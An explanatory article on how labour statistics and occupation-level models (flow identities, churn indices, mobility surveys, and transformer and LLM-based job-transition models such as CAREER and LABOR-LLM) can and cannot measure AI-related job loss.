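# Automation exposure and occupational change: what occupation-level prediction models can and cannot say about future job loss

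## Job loss, occupational decline and the flows that connect them

Researchers use two kinds of statistical model to discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) may change employment. Both work at the level of the occupation, the category official statistics use to classify a person's work, such as cashier, nurse or accountant. A transition model uses a worker's history to estimate the probability that they will hold each occupation next. An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. Workers and ministers tend to want to know something different, which is whether these jobs will disappear.

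A question about job loss can mean several things, and people who ask about one often get an answer about another. In November 2026 Catherine Fookes, a British member of parliament, asked the Work and Pensions Secretary what he had discussed with colleagues about AI's effect on the number of entry-level job opportunities. In the written reply, which UK Parliament published as *Employment* (2026), the minister Andrew Western described training schemes and a new research institute. He wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", and that the government was watching for future effects, including on entry-level openings. His evidence concerned existing workers rather than the people seeking entry-level jobs whom Fookes had asked about. Her worry and his answer could both be right, because an employer can stop hiring school-leavers without replacing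 any existing employees.

Someone who asks whether cashiers' jobs will disappear may want to know whether machines will do the scanning, whether a particular cashier will be dismissed, or whether the country will have fewer cashiers in ten years. A nineteen-year-old may only want to know whether shops will still be hiring. The answers to these questions can differ for the same occupation in the same year.

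### Tasks, jobs and occupations

The International Labour Office (2007), whose classification many countries follow, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar. Here we use "job" slightly more narrowly to mean one position with one employer.

A task is a piece of work inside a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*, an entry in the US government's careers handbook, lists scanning purchases, greeting customers, handling returns, checking the ages of people who buy alcohol, counting the till and sometimes stocking shelves. When a shop installs self-service checkouts, customers take over much of the scanning, and a cashier may spend the shift overseeing the machines instead. The cashier's job still exists, though it has lost most of one task. If the shop then needs six cashiers instead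 of eight, two jobs are lost. The occupation shrinks only if other shops have not added at least two cashier jobs in the meantime.

Changing jobs is also different from changing occupations. A cashier who moves to a competing supermarket changes jobs but stays in the same occupation, while one who becomes a manager at the same supermarket changes occupation without changing employer. The first kind of move is much more common. In its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares 66.1 million departures from jobs in 2018 with an estimated 18.9 million departures from occupations. Part of the gap arises because the Bureau counts people as having left an occupation only if they move to a quite different group of occupations or stay out of the labour force for at least four months. The number of people leaving jobs is therefore a poor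 estimate of the number leaving an occupation.

### Separation, displacement, attrition, decline

A separation is the end of a worker's employment with an employer, for any reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 21,000 US workplaces, divides separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which are mostly retirements, deaths, disability and transfers between sites. Employers reported 62.8 million separations in 2025, including 38.0 million quits and 21.2 million layoffs and discharges.

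Displacement is a narrower category, covering only separations forced on workers because their work is no longer wanted. The turnover survey's count of layoffs and discharges also includes people who were not displaced, such as a supermarket cashier fired for stealing or a shop's Christmas staff let go in January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore measures displacement by surveying households. Its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. It reports 7.4 million such workers for the three years from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year.

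By comparison, there were 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025 alone. The layoff survey counts events, while the other survey counts people, so a worker laid off by two employers in one year appears twice in the layoff total. Even allowing for that, the total is probably many times the number of people whose work has disappeared.

Displacement concerns a worker and an employer, and need not reflect any change in the occupation. A hospital that closes displaces its nurses even if every other hospital in the region is short of them. Occupational decline is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation, whatever the cause. One cause is attrition, in which employers do not replace workers who leave. Suppose a library has five cataloguers, one retires, and the council leaves the post empty. If libraries elsewhere do the same, the occupation of cataloguer declines without anyone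 being displaced.

### The identity

Employment in an occupation is a stock, and the people who enter and leave it are flows. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + N_t - L_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the number of people employed in the occupation this year, $N_t$ is the number who enter it before next year's count, and $L_t$ is the number who leave it in that time. The equation holds by definition for any occupation and any technology.

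Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, reach the same result from a grid that sorts people by where they are at two dates. They use the grid to estimate how many openings an occupation will have.

| First date | Later: in occupation X | Later: in another occupation | Later: out of the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| In occupation X | A (stays) | B (transfers out) | C (exits) |
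| In another occupation | D (transfers in) | E | F |
| Out of the labour force | G (enters) | H | I |

The net change in employment in X is (D + G) − (B + C). Wolf and Lockard point out that entries and exits have no fixed relationship, so the number of newcomers cannot be inferred from this year's retirements. Their grid omits unemployed people. This omission does little harm when counting openings, but it matters a good deal when studying job loss because many workers become unemployed straight after a layoff.

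So for the present purpose it helps to divide leavers by how they went:

leavers = quits to other occupations + layoffs + exits from the labour force

"Layoffs" in this sum covers only people whose layoff takes them out of the occupation. A cashier who loses a job in March and is working as a cashier at another shop by June has had a separation, and perhaps a displacement, but is still a cashier at the next annual count.

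### Shrinking without layoffs

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if fewer people enter it than leave. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people. In an ordinary year, 6,000 of them quit for other occupations, 4,000 retire or otherwise leave the labour force, and employers hire 7,000 newcomers. Employment falls by 3%, to 97,000. If the same rates continued, with 10% leaving and 7% arriving each year, employment would fall to about 74,000 after ten years, still without any layoffs.

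The people who lose out are those who might have entered the occupation. Employers hired 3,000 fewer people than the 10,000 needed to keep it at its old size, so 3,000 potential entrants did something else, or nothing. Most of them will never know they were affected, and layoff statistics don't include them.

Real occupations can work like this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US cashiers will fall from 3,106,300 in 2025 to 2,905,700 in 2035, because of self-service checkouts and online shopping. It also projects about 521,300 openings for cashiers every year, all of them to replace people who leave. The identity supplies the missing number. A fall of about 20,000 a year together with 521,300 openings implies that some 541,000 cashiers leave the occupation annually. Shops could bring about the whole projected decline by leaving one departure in 27 unfilled. (They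 will not manage it so neatly. A shop that closes has to lay off its cashiers, whatever the turnover is in the next town.)

Cashiers are an extreme case, since about 17% of them leave in a year on these figures. But in most declining occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more workers to leave than jobs to disappear, so most of those occupations still have openings. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, the most of any major occupational group, and names automation tools, including AI, as a likely cause. That is a fall of 4.0% over ten years, or around 0.4% a year. Ordinary turnover is many times larger and could in principle absorb the loss.

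Some early accounts from companies fit the pattern. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, interviewed people at 58 businesses that use it, and they described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to a summary by Neely (2026), *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job to an eliminated position. A vendor's interviews with its own customers cannot give a rate for the whole economy. About a third of the reductions came from attrition, with posts left empty after a resignation, but most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. Those companies may employ as many people as before, but fewer than they would have without AI. The identity does not capture this shortfall because it compares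 one year with the next, not with a world without AI.

### How fast attrition can go

Attrition can shrink an occupation only as fast as people would leave anyway. If employers in the imaginary occupation stopped hiring altogether, it would shrink by 10% a year. Any faster decline would require layoffs, or something that drives more people to quit. The pace of a decline therefore matters at least as much as its size. Halving the occupation over fifteen years requires a fall of about 4.5% a year, which employers could achieve while still hiring. Halving it over three years requires a fall of about 21% a year, so even with a complete hiring freeze, employers would have to lay off roughly a tenth of the workforce annually.

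The limit also changes over time, and it can tighten when workers have fewer other jobs to go to. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the quits rate as a measure of workers' willingness or ability to leave their jobs. Between 2024 and 2025, annual quits in the United States fell by 1.3 million while layoffs and discharges rose by 1.2 million, and total separations hardly changed. An employer relying on resignations to shrink a department would have waited longer in 2025 than in 2024. Older workers retire more but switch occupations less, so the rate at which people leave an occupation will change if it stops taking in young people.

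### Growing with layoffs

An occupation can also grow while many of its workers lose their jobs. For example, it might start the year with 100,000 people. During the year, employers lay off 8,000 who do not return to the occupation, 5,000 quit for other occupations, and 3,000 leave the labour force. Other employers, perhaps in another region or using newer methods, hire 20,000 newcomers. Employment in the occupation grows by 4%, to 104,000, despite the 8,000 layoffs.

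| | Attrition | Growth with layoffs | Rapid decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Quits to other occupations | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Exits from the labour force | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Entrants | 7,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Employed a year later | 97,000 | 104,000 | 85,000 |

Layoffs are routine even when an economy's total employment is growing. American employers made 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in a year when hires (63.0 million) slightly exceeded separations (62.8 million).

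The number of layoffs cannot be calculated from the change in employment alone. In an occupation of 100,000 people, employment falls by 3% if 10,000 leave voluntarily and 7,000 join. It also falls by 3% if 18,000 leave, 8,000 of them through layoffs, and 15,000 join. Turning a forecast of occupational decline into a forecast of job loss therefore requires estimates of hiring and of departures other than layoffs.

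Transition models describe where workers go, and exposure scores describe which work a technology might reach, but neither estimates how many people employers will want to hire. People combine the two hoping to see where AI might reduce employment and which other jobs the affected workers could move to. This is worth trying because, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs*, an occupation can be more exposed than its own score suggests if it is closely connected to others that AI affects heavily. For example, a bookkeeper who would usually move into payroll work has fewer options if AI can do payroll too.

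## How much occupational churn there is, and how it is measured

Millions of Americans change occupation in a year. "Occupational churn" can mean all of these moves, or only the net change in the size of occupations after opposite moves cancel. If a bookkeeper moves into payroll work and a payroll clerk moves into bookkeeping, two people have changed occupation but neither occupation has grown or shrunk. The total number of moves is usually several times larger than the net change, and the two can trend in opposite directions for decades.

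### Moves and their net effect

Gross mobility is the share of workers who change occupation in a period. Net reallocation is the change in how total employment divides among occupations, and the usual formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,t+1} - s_{i,t} \right|$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is occupation $i$'s share of all employment at date $t$. The half is there because every point of share that one occupation gains is a point that others lose, so the plain sum counts each shift twice.

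Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 50 are clerks, 30 are drivers and 20 are nurses. A year later it has 48 clerks, 30 drivers and 22 nurses. The shares have changed by 2, 0 and 2 points, which add up to 4, so net reallocation is 2%. But ten people may have moved:

| From | To | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Nurse | 4 |
| Nurse | Clerk | 2 |
| Clerk | Driver | 2 |
| Driver | Clerk | 2 |

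In that case gross mobility is 10%, five times the net figure. The same headcounts would also result if two clerks became nurses and everyone else stayed put. They would even result if nobody changed occupation at all, because two clerks retired and two new graduates started as nurses. (So net reallocation can exceed gross mobility when an occupation shrinks by attrition.)

### The American record since 1880

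Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured net reallocation in the United States over about 140 years. They used the census from 1880 to 2000 (without 1890), the American Community Survey from 2001 to 2022, and the monthly Current Population Survey up to April 2024. They sorted civilian workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad occupation groups, such as sales or transportation, and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, ignoring whether the share rose or fell. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 points to the total, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4.

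They don't halve the total, so their figures are twice what the formula above would give. They plot the decade totals without printing the values, but the chart's scale in the 2025 edition, *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, ends at 0.25. This means that no more than about an eighth of employment shifted between groups in any decade it shows.

The groups are broad because many narrower occupations can't be tracked from 1880 to the present. In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming gives the examples of software engineers, who didn't exist in 1880, and canalmen, who no longer do. But broad groups hide changes within each group. If railways cut 1,000 brakemen and haulage firms hire 1,000 truck drivers, transportation's share of employment stays the same and measured churn is zero.

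| Period | Churn relative to other periods | Some of the main shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | Higher than in any decade of the computer era | Farming's share falls by nearly 8 points |
| 1940–1970 | The highest in the series | Farming's share falls by more than 13 points; transportation goes from 15% to 8% |
| 1990s, 2000s and 2010–2019 | Among the lowest | Secretarial and clerical work shrinks; managerial work grows |
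| 2010–2022 | Higher than in any period since the 1970s | Retail sales and office support shrink; technical and managerial work grows |

Deming and colleagues conclude that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period for occupations in nearly 150 years, even though personal computers, the web and smartphones spread during those years and there was much public worry about robots. They attribute this stability mainly to how profound the earlier changes were. For example, the share of American workers in farming fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970.

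Even that upheaval was slow. Farming's share of employment fell by 20 to 25% per decade for a century, or between 2% and 3% a year. An occupation that 10% of workers leave each year anyway could shrink that fast through attrition alone.

After 2019 the picture changes. "From 2019 onward, it looks like things were changing quite a lot," Deming told Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025). He and his co-authors had expected to report that little was happening. They point to four trends:

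- Growth has shifted towards well-paid occupations, where in the 2000s it had been at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale.
- Employment in low-paid service work has stopped growing.
- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics occupations went from 6.5% of jobs in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.
- Retail sales occupations fell from 7.5% of jobs in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023.

How much of this is due to AI? Generative AI can explain very little of the rise up to 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. Extending the series to 2024, with a different survey, raised churn only slightly further. Deming and colleagues have an older kind of AI in mind, the prediction software that online retailers use to recommend products and stock warehouses, and they call the evidence suggestive. Deming also lists higher wages, a tight labour market and the pandemic as possible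 reasons for the stall in service work. (Summers was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out.)

The jump in churn would look smaller as a yearly rate, because the low figure for the 2010s covers nine years and the high figure covers twelve. If employment shares had changed at a constant pace, the longer period would show a third more churn. That probably doesn't explain the whole jump, since churn went from near the bottom of the ranking to above every decade since the 1970s.

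The paper's abstract describes retail sales employment as having "declined by 25 percent", which refers to the occupation's share of all jobs. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000, which is closer to a tenth. The share fell by more because the economy added more than 19 million jobs in the same decade. An occupation can lose share even while adding jobs, if it grows more slowly than total employment.

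### Atkinson and Wu's earlier series

Seven years earlier, *False Alarmism* (2017), by Robert Atkinson and John Wu, had reported a similar long decline in churn. Atkinson and Wu wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster technological change, to show that fears of unprecedented disruption were unfounded. Its data also come from the census, but they start in 1850 and use much finer occupational categories.

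Atkinson and Wu compare each occupation's growth over a decade with the growth of all employment. If an occupation grows by 4% while total employment grows by 10%, it has fallen behind by 6%. They convert these gaps into numbers of jobs, add them up regardless of sign, and divide by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. With a little algebra this becomes

$$C = (1+g)\sum_i \left| s_{i,t+1} - s_{i,t} \right|$$

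where $g$ is the growth of total employment over the decade. So this is the unhalved sum again, scaled up when the workforce is growing fast. It makes a real difference in the nineteenth century, when the labour force grew by more than 40% every decade. The 60% churn that ITIF reports for the 1850s corresponds to net reallocation of at most 21% or so.

Atkinson and Wu ran the calculation twice, once using the 1950 occupation codes for the whole period and once using the 2010 codes from 1950 onwards.

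| Period | Churn with 1950 codes | Churn with 2010 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1860 | 60% | |
| 1880–1900 (two decades) | 22% | |
| 1960s | above 25% | 46% |
| 1980s and 1990s | around 20% | |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 (five years) | 6% | 10% |

More detailed codes produce more churn, because a shift between two narrow occupations disappears when one code covers both. Measured churn in the 2000s is 14% or 18%, depending only on the codebook. A churn rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many occupations were used to calculate it, and the levels in this table cannot sensibly be compared with those of Deming and colleagues.

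A second calculation in the report counts an occupation as declining only if it lost jobs in absolute terms. This gives lower rates but a similar pattern over time, and the two series have a correlation of about 0.9. They differ most in the nineteenth century, when the workforce was growing and a lot of relative decline involved no loss of jobs. Between 1880 and 1900, the number of people working on American farms rose by 14%, while farming's share of employment fell by 13%.

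ITIF's finding that churn had reached a historic low by 2015 is partly due to the last period covering only five years. Under the 2010 occupation codes, churn of 10% in five years is, if anything, a slightly faster pace than 18% in ten. But the larger fall, from 46% in the 1960s to 18% in the 2000s, compares full decades and is far too big to result from slower workforce growth. Deming and colleagues find the same fall using different occupational groups, so the evidence that churn was low after about 1980 looks solid.

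The two series differ more for the late nineteenth century. Deming and colleagues rank 1880–1900 above any decade of the computer era, though they acknowledge that treating two decades as one may overstate the pace. In Atkinson and Wu's series, occupations changed barely more over those twenty years than in the 1980s alone.

Old census data also contain breaks that can look like large changes in employment. The number of decorators and window dressers rose for at least 70 years up to 1960, then fell to zero in 1970 because the occupation codes changed. The data show 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. Atkinson and Wu adjusted such figures by hand. They set the number of decorators to zero in both 1960 and 1970, and for college presidents in 1940 they used the midpoint of the 1930 and 1950 figures. They acknowledge that ten-year comparisons miss an occupation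 that collapses and recovers within the decade, even if the collapse was hard on its workers.

ITIF still argues that churn is falling. Its *An AI Job Apocalypse* (2025) supports the claim with a chart of quarterly job losses as a share of employment. That share doesn't measure occupational churn, because one employer can cut jobs while another adds the same number in the same occupation. It could therefore keep falling during a period of rapid net shifts in employment between occupations, and Deming and colleagues' figures suggest that the years after 2019 were such a period.

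### How many people change occupation

Net reallocation can be measured with only a headcount of each occupation at two dates, but measuring gross mobility requires knowing each person's occupation at both dates, and estimates of it vary much more.

Kambourov and Manovskii (2008), in *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States*, found that mobility was high and rose substantially between 1968 and 1997. They used data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same families over time. Although Americans switched occupations more often over those decades, net reallocation, meaning change in the overall mix of occupations, mostly fell.

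vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff (2020), in *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey*, tackled a conflict inside the government's main household survey. One can measure mobility from it by asking people in a single interview about their work now and last year (the retrospective method), or by linking a person's answers from interviews at different dates (the longitudinal method). The two methods give substantially different levels and even different trends. The published version estimates true mobility and the error in both measures together, for 1981 to 2018. vom Lehn and colleagues conclude that mobility has been trending down, particularly since 2000, and that it is 2 to 3 percentage points, or 60 to 70%, above the retrospective figure. Those numbers imply a retrospective rate of roughly 3 to 5% a year and a corrected rate of roughly 5 to 8%.

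The findings that occupational mobility rose and that it fell may both be right, since most of the period with rising mobility comes before 2000 and the clearest fall comes after. However, the studies overlap in the 1980s and 1990s, and they use different surveys and corrections.

Three choices account for most of the disagreement between estimates of occupational mobility. One is the length of time between observations. Most studies compare years, but some, such as Moscarini and Thomsson's, compare consecutive months. A barman who tries warehouse work in March and goes back to the bar in June has moved twice in a monthly count but not at all in a count from January to January. Twelve monthly rates can therefore add up to more than the annual rate. Retrospective questions about last year's main job can instead understate annual mobility, because someone who kept that job until December and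 answers the survey in March has had only three months in which to move.

The number of workers counted as changing occupation, like net reallocation, depends on how detailed the occupation codes are. A cashier who becomes a sales assistant has changed occupation in a detailed classification, but not in one that puts all sales jobs in a single group.

The remaining difficulty is miscoding, and it can be larger than the thing being measured. Survey staff assign codes from short descriptions of people's work. Someone who "does the accounts for a small firm" may end up as a bookkeeper one year and an accountant the next without having changed anything. Suppose that 4% of workers really change occupation in a year, and that for 10% of those who stay put, the two codes disagree. If every real move also shows up as a move, the measured rate is

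$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.10 = 0.136$$

or nearly 14%. More than two-thirds of the apparent movers have not moved.

Errors like this can also create false trends. If coding disagreement in the example rose from 10% to 12%, measured mobility would rise from 13.6% to 15.5% while true mobility stayed at 4%. Vom Lehn and colleagues find that the error in longitudinal measures is large and has been growing. Shorter windows make the problem worse because they involve more comparisons, each of which can record a false move. A monthly disagreement of 1% produces about twelve points of false mobility over a year.

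Kambourov and Manovskii dealt with the problem by using supplementary files in which the survey's staff had recoded earlier answers. Kambourov and Manovskii (2012) later found substantial noise in the occupational switches recorded in the March Current Population Survey, a standard source for such work. Transition models trained on linked survey records learn from the same false switches.

Random miscoding does much less damage to measures of net reallocation than to measures of gross mobility. If staff code some bookkeepers as accountants and a similar number of accountants as bookkeepers, the errors roughly cancel in the headcounts. Employers could also supply better headcounts. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a study of how workers move out of shrinking occupations, takes occupation sizes largely from a survey of workplaces. According to its appendix, managers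 are probably more accurate about their employees' occupations than the employees are. The study still drops any occupation whose size changes by more than 400% between two years, to guard against changes in the codes. A workplace survey cannot replace household data for measuring gross mobility, because it counts positions and does not follow people between jobs.

For the 2000s, halving Atkinson and Wu's 18% gives a net change of about 9% over ten years, or 0.9% a year. Corrected gross mobility, at 5 to 8% a year, is roughly six to nine times as large. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the net figure misses changes that reverse within the decade, but most occupational moves still seem to cancel out.

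### The mix of occupations since ChatGPT

Decade-long comparisons are too slow to show what AI is doing now. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published a faster measure by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. They used an index of dissimilarity, the standard name for the half-sum formula when one date serves as a fixed baseline, in this case the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each later month, the index gives the share of employment that would have to shift between occupations to restore the November 2022 mix.

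The team calculated the same index for the periods when personal computers and then the internet were spreading through workplaces. These comparisons are essential because sampling error pushes the index above zero even when the mix of occupations hasn't changed. The error makes each occupation's share look a little too high or too low, and these errors don't cancel because the index adds up absolute differences. If a survey draws 60,000 workers at random at each of two dates and sorts them into 500 equally common occupations, the index will be about 5% even if nothing has changed. With 20 occupations, it will be about 1%. Averaging over several months reduces the problem, but a reading is still hard to interpret without comparing it to an earlier period with similar data and a similar number of months since the start.

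The Yale Budget Lab team first found that the occupational mix had changed somewhat faster than in the earlier periods. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes the team as saying that this was "not a large difference and predates the widespread introduction of AI". If the mix was already changing faster before many firms used generative AI, something else must have started the acceleration, and the jump that Deming and colleagues found between 2019 and 2022 fits that reading. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the team described the 33 months since ChatGPT's release as broadly stable.

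The Budget Lab's newest analysis dates from 14 October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Lab again found no clear link between shifts in the occupational mix and AI's arrival in the workforce. It also found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The article gives no value for the index, so it doesn't show whether the mix is changing faster than it was a year earlier.

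Dave Friedman, a commentator who writes on Substack, objects that AI has changed work and that tools of this kind cannot detect the change. He has a point about tasks. A translator who now corrects machine drafts all day is still counted as a translator, so the index doesn't change. This limits what the index covers but doesn't make the finding wrong. Large shifts of employment between occupations would raise the index, and up to October 2026 the Budget Lab had not found such shifts clearly following AI.

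### What a churn figure can show

A low total is compatible with disaster in a single occupation. The United States had about 180,000 travel agents at the turn of the millennium and just over 90,000 in 2015, after customers started booking online. In an economy of around 140 million jobs, the disappearance of 90,000 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the plain sum of share changes. Over the same fifteen years the number of telephone operators fell by 57% and the number of data-entry clerks by 41%. All of this happened in what both long series record as one of the calmest periods in American history. (Even the travel agents' story is less simple than it looks, since there were more of them in 2015 than in 2010.)

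Larger occupations can also shrink a lot while adding little to the total. Secretaries, typists and other front-office staff went from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024. Their share fell by more than 60%, but because the decline took 34 years, it adds only about one percentage point per decade to Deming and colleagues' sum.

A low churn index is therefore weak evidence that any particular occupation is safe. It is better evidence against the claim that technology is already disrupting employment across the economy, since that would require many occupations, or a few very large ones, to change at once.

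High churn isn't necessarily bad for workers. In Atkinson and Wu's series with modern codes, churn peaked in the 1960s, when productivity and median wages both rose by more than 30%. Employers cut 1.8 million office clerks in that decade, but they also added 885,000 janitors, 700,000 nursing aides and 600,000 secondary-school teachers. Absolute losses in shrinking occupations were greatest in the 1940s, at almost 9% of jobs. Private household work lost 452,000 people in that decade, partly because wartime factories needed them, and many of those maids and cooks were presumably glad to leave.

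Atkinson and Wu go further and treat low churn as a problem because they see it as a sign of weak productivity growth. Their narrower observation, that quarterly job gains fell along with job losses between 1995 and 2015, doesn't depend on that view. When churn is low, workers are less likely to lose a job but may also find it harder to get a better one.

Measures of churn also don't show what caused it. The number of American child-care workers nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, in part because more families had both parents in work. For the 2000s, Atkinson and Wu assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations and technology caused the rest. Some of the measured change may reflect new job titles rather than different work. Deming and colleagues count four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and they suspect that some of the increase comes from firms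 using the title "manager" for people they would once have called supervisors.

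## What a model of job transitions predicts

Measures of churn count how many people changed occupation. Transition models use similar records to predict a particular worker's next occupation. Recent models do this much better than the tables economists used for decades. But their accuracy depends on employers continuing to hire roughly as they did in the years on record, and one of the main fears about AI is that it will change hiring.

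### A table of past moves

The simplest transition model is a table of frequencies. Suppose a survey follows 1,000 cashiers for a year. At the end, 830 are still cashiers, 60 are sales assistants, 50 have left the labour force, 30 are unemployed and 30 are in other occupations. The table then gives every cashier an 83% chance of still being a cashier next year and a 6% chance of being a sales assistant. If $n_{ij}$ people went from occupation $i$ to occupation $j$, then

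$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

"Unemployed" and "out of the labour force" count as destinations, just as occupations do. In a first-order Markov model like this one, the prediction depends on the latest occupation and on nothing earlier.

Rare moves are a problem for such a table. *LABOR-LLM* (Athey, Brunborg and colleagues, 2024) uses 335 possible outcomes, so its table has about 112,000 cells. Its largest source is the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), the family survey that Kambourov and Manovskii also used, and the training portion of that data contains only about 85,000 moves. Many cells are therefore empty, and an empty cell would mean the move is impossible. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every cell.

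The table also ignores most of a person's history. A qualified nurse who has worked as a cashier for a year gets the same prediction as someone who has been a cashier for twenty years. A table based on the last two occupations could give them different predictions, but it would need more than 37 million cells.

### Scoring the predictions

Counting correct guesses is a poor way to compare transition models, because most people stay where they are. In Athey and colleagues' PSID data, the rule "same occupation as last time" is right for about 57% of people with an earlier record, and it never predicts a move. Researchers instead look at the probability that a model gave to whatever each person actually did. If $p_i$ is that probability for observation $i$, and there are $n$ observations, then

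$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes, so lower is better. A model that gave every outcome the same chance would score 335 here.

For example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to what three workers went on to do has a perplexity of 1.4. If a fourth worker then does something to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises to 4.1. Perplexity increases sharply when something happens that the model rated as nearly impossible.

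### CAREER: stay or move, then where to

*CAREER* (Vafa, Palikot and colleagues, 2022) predicts a worker's next occupation from their whole job history. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which predict the next word from the words before it. CAREER turns the job history, together with facts such as education and region, into a list of 192 numbers, $h$, and then makes its prediction in two stages.

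The first stage gives the probability that the worker changes occupation at all:

$$P(\text{move}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\cdot h}}$$

The second gives the probability of each destination $j$ if the worker does move, leaving out the current occupation:

$$P(j \mid \text{move}) = \frac{e^{\beta_j\cdot h}}{\sum_{k\neq\text{current}} e^{\beta_k\cdot h}}$$

Here $\eta$ and $\beta_j$ are lists of weights estimated from data, with a separate $\beta_j$ for each occupation. The probability of staying is $1-P(\text{move})$, and the probability of moving to $j$ is $P(\text{move})$ times the probability of choosing $j$ given a move. If a cashier has a 20% chance of moving, and 30% of such moves would be into sales assistant jobs, the chance of becoming a sales assistant is 6%.

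Splitting the problem this way accounts for much of the improvement. In Vafa and colleagues' test on PSID, an older regression model scored 18.97 and the full version of CAREER scored 13.88. When they added the same two stages to the regression, its score improved to 15.60. So about two-thirds of the gap came from treating "stay or move" as a separate question, which doesn't require a transformer.

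Vafa and colleagues also tested models on resumes, including a transformer that saw only the sequence of occupations. For people returning to an occupation they had held before the previous year, like the nurse above, perplexity was 259 for a first-order table and 36 for the transformer. For people entering an occupation that was new to them, it was 480 for the table and 429 for the transformer. Knowing someone's full job history helps a great deal in predicting a return to an old occupation but only a little in predicting a move to a new one. This makes the transformer less useful for predicting where workers will go if their occupation shrinks, because many of them will have to enter one they have never held.

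A network with 5.6 million adjustable weights needs more careers than any survey contains. Vafa and colleagues therefore first trained CAREER on 23.7 million American resumes (pretraining), then continued training it on surveys designed to represent the population (fine-tuning). The resumes came from Zippia, a career-planning company, and contain 245 million yearly entries. The surveys were PSID and two cohorts of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth: NLSY79, which has followed people who were in their teens or early twenties in 1979, and NLSY97, which has followed people who were in their teens in 1997. Each survey supplied about 9,000 to 12,000 people.

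The resumes are far from representative of the workforce. College graduates make up 56% of them, compared with 23 to 29% in the surveys, and manual labourers make up 7%, compared with 12 to 17%. Resumes also don't list unemployment, so the codes for "unemployed", "out of the labour force" and "in school" started with random values at the fine-tuning step. Everything CAREER encodes about losing or leaving work therefore comes from the small surveys. The 24 million resumes help it predict which occupation a worker moves to next, but they hardly help it predict who will end up without work.

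### LABOR-LLM: careers as text

Athey and colleagues, a team that overlaps with CAREER's, replaced the resumes with a general language model. They used Llama-2, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. They rewrote each survey record as a short document resembling a resume, with a line for each interview giving the year, education and occupation. To get a prediction, they cut the document off just before an occupation and read off the probability that the model gave to each possible title as the continuation. A title usually consists of several tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, so its probability is a product:

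$$P(\text{title}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(w_k \mid \text{history}, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

Without fine-tuning, this works very badly. The smaller Llama-2 scored 362 on PSID, which is worse than a uniform guess. That is possible because the model gave much of its probability to phrases that aren't on the list of occupations. After Athey and colleagues fine-tuned it on the survey documents, it did slightly better than CAREER.

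Some of this success comes from the meaning of the job titles. Replacing them with arbitrary codes, so that "cashiers" became something like "job_045", raised perplexity on PSID from 8.2 to 8.8. However, the most common occupation in the PSID data is apparently "postmasters and mail superintendents", with more than four times as many observations as elementary and middle school teachers, probably because the conversion between classifications attached that title to a catch-all code for managers. The model can still learn how people with that code behave, but anyone who took the titles in its predictions literally would greatly overestimate the number of postmasters.

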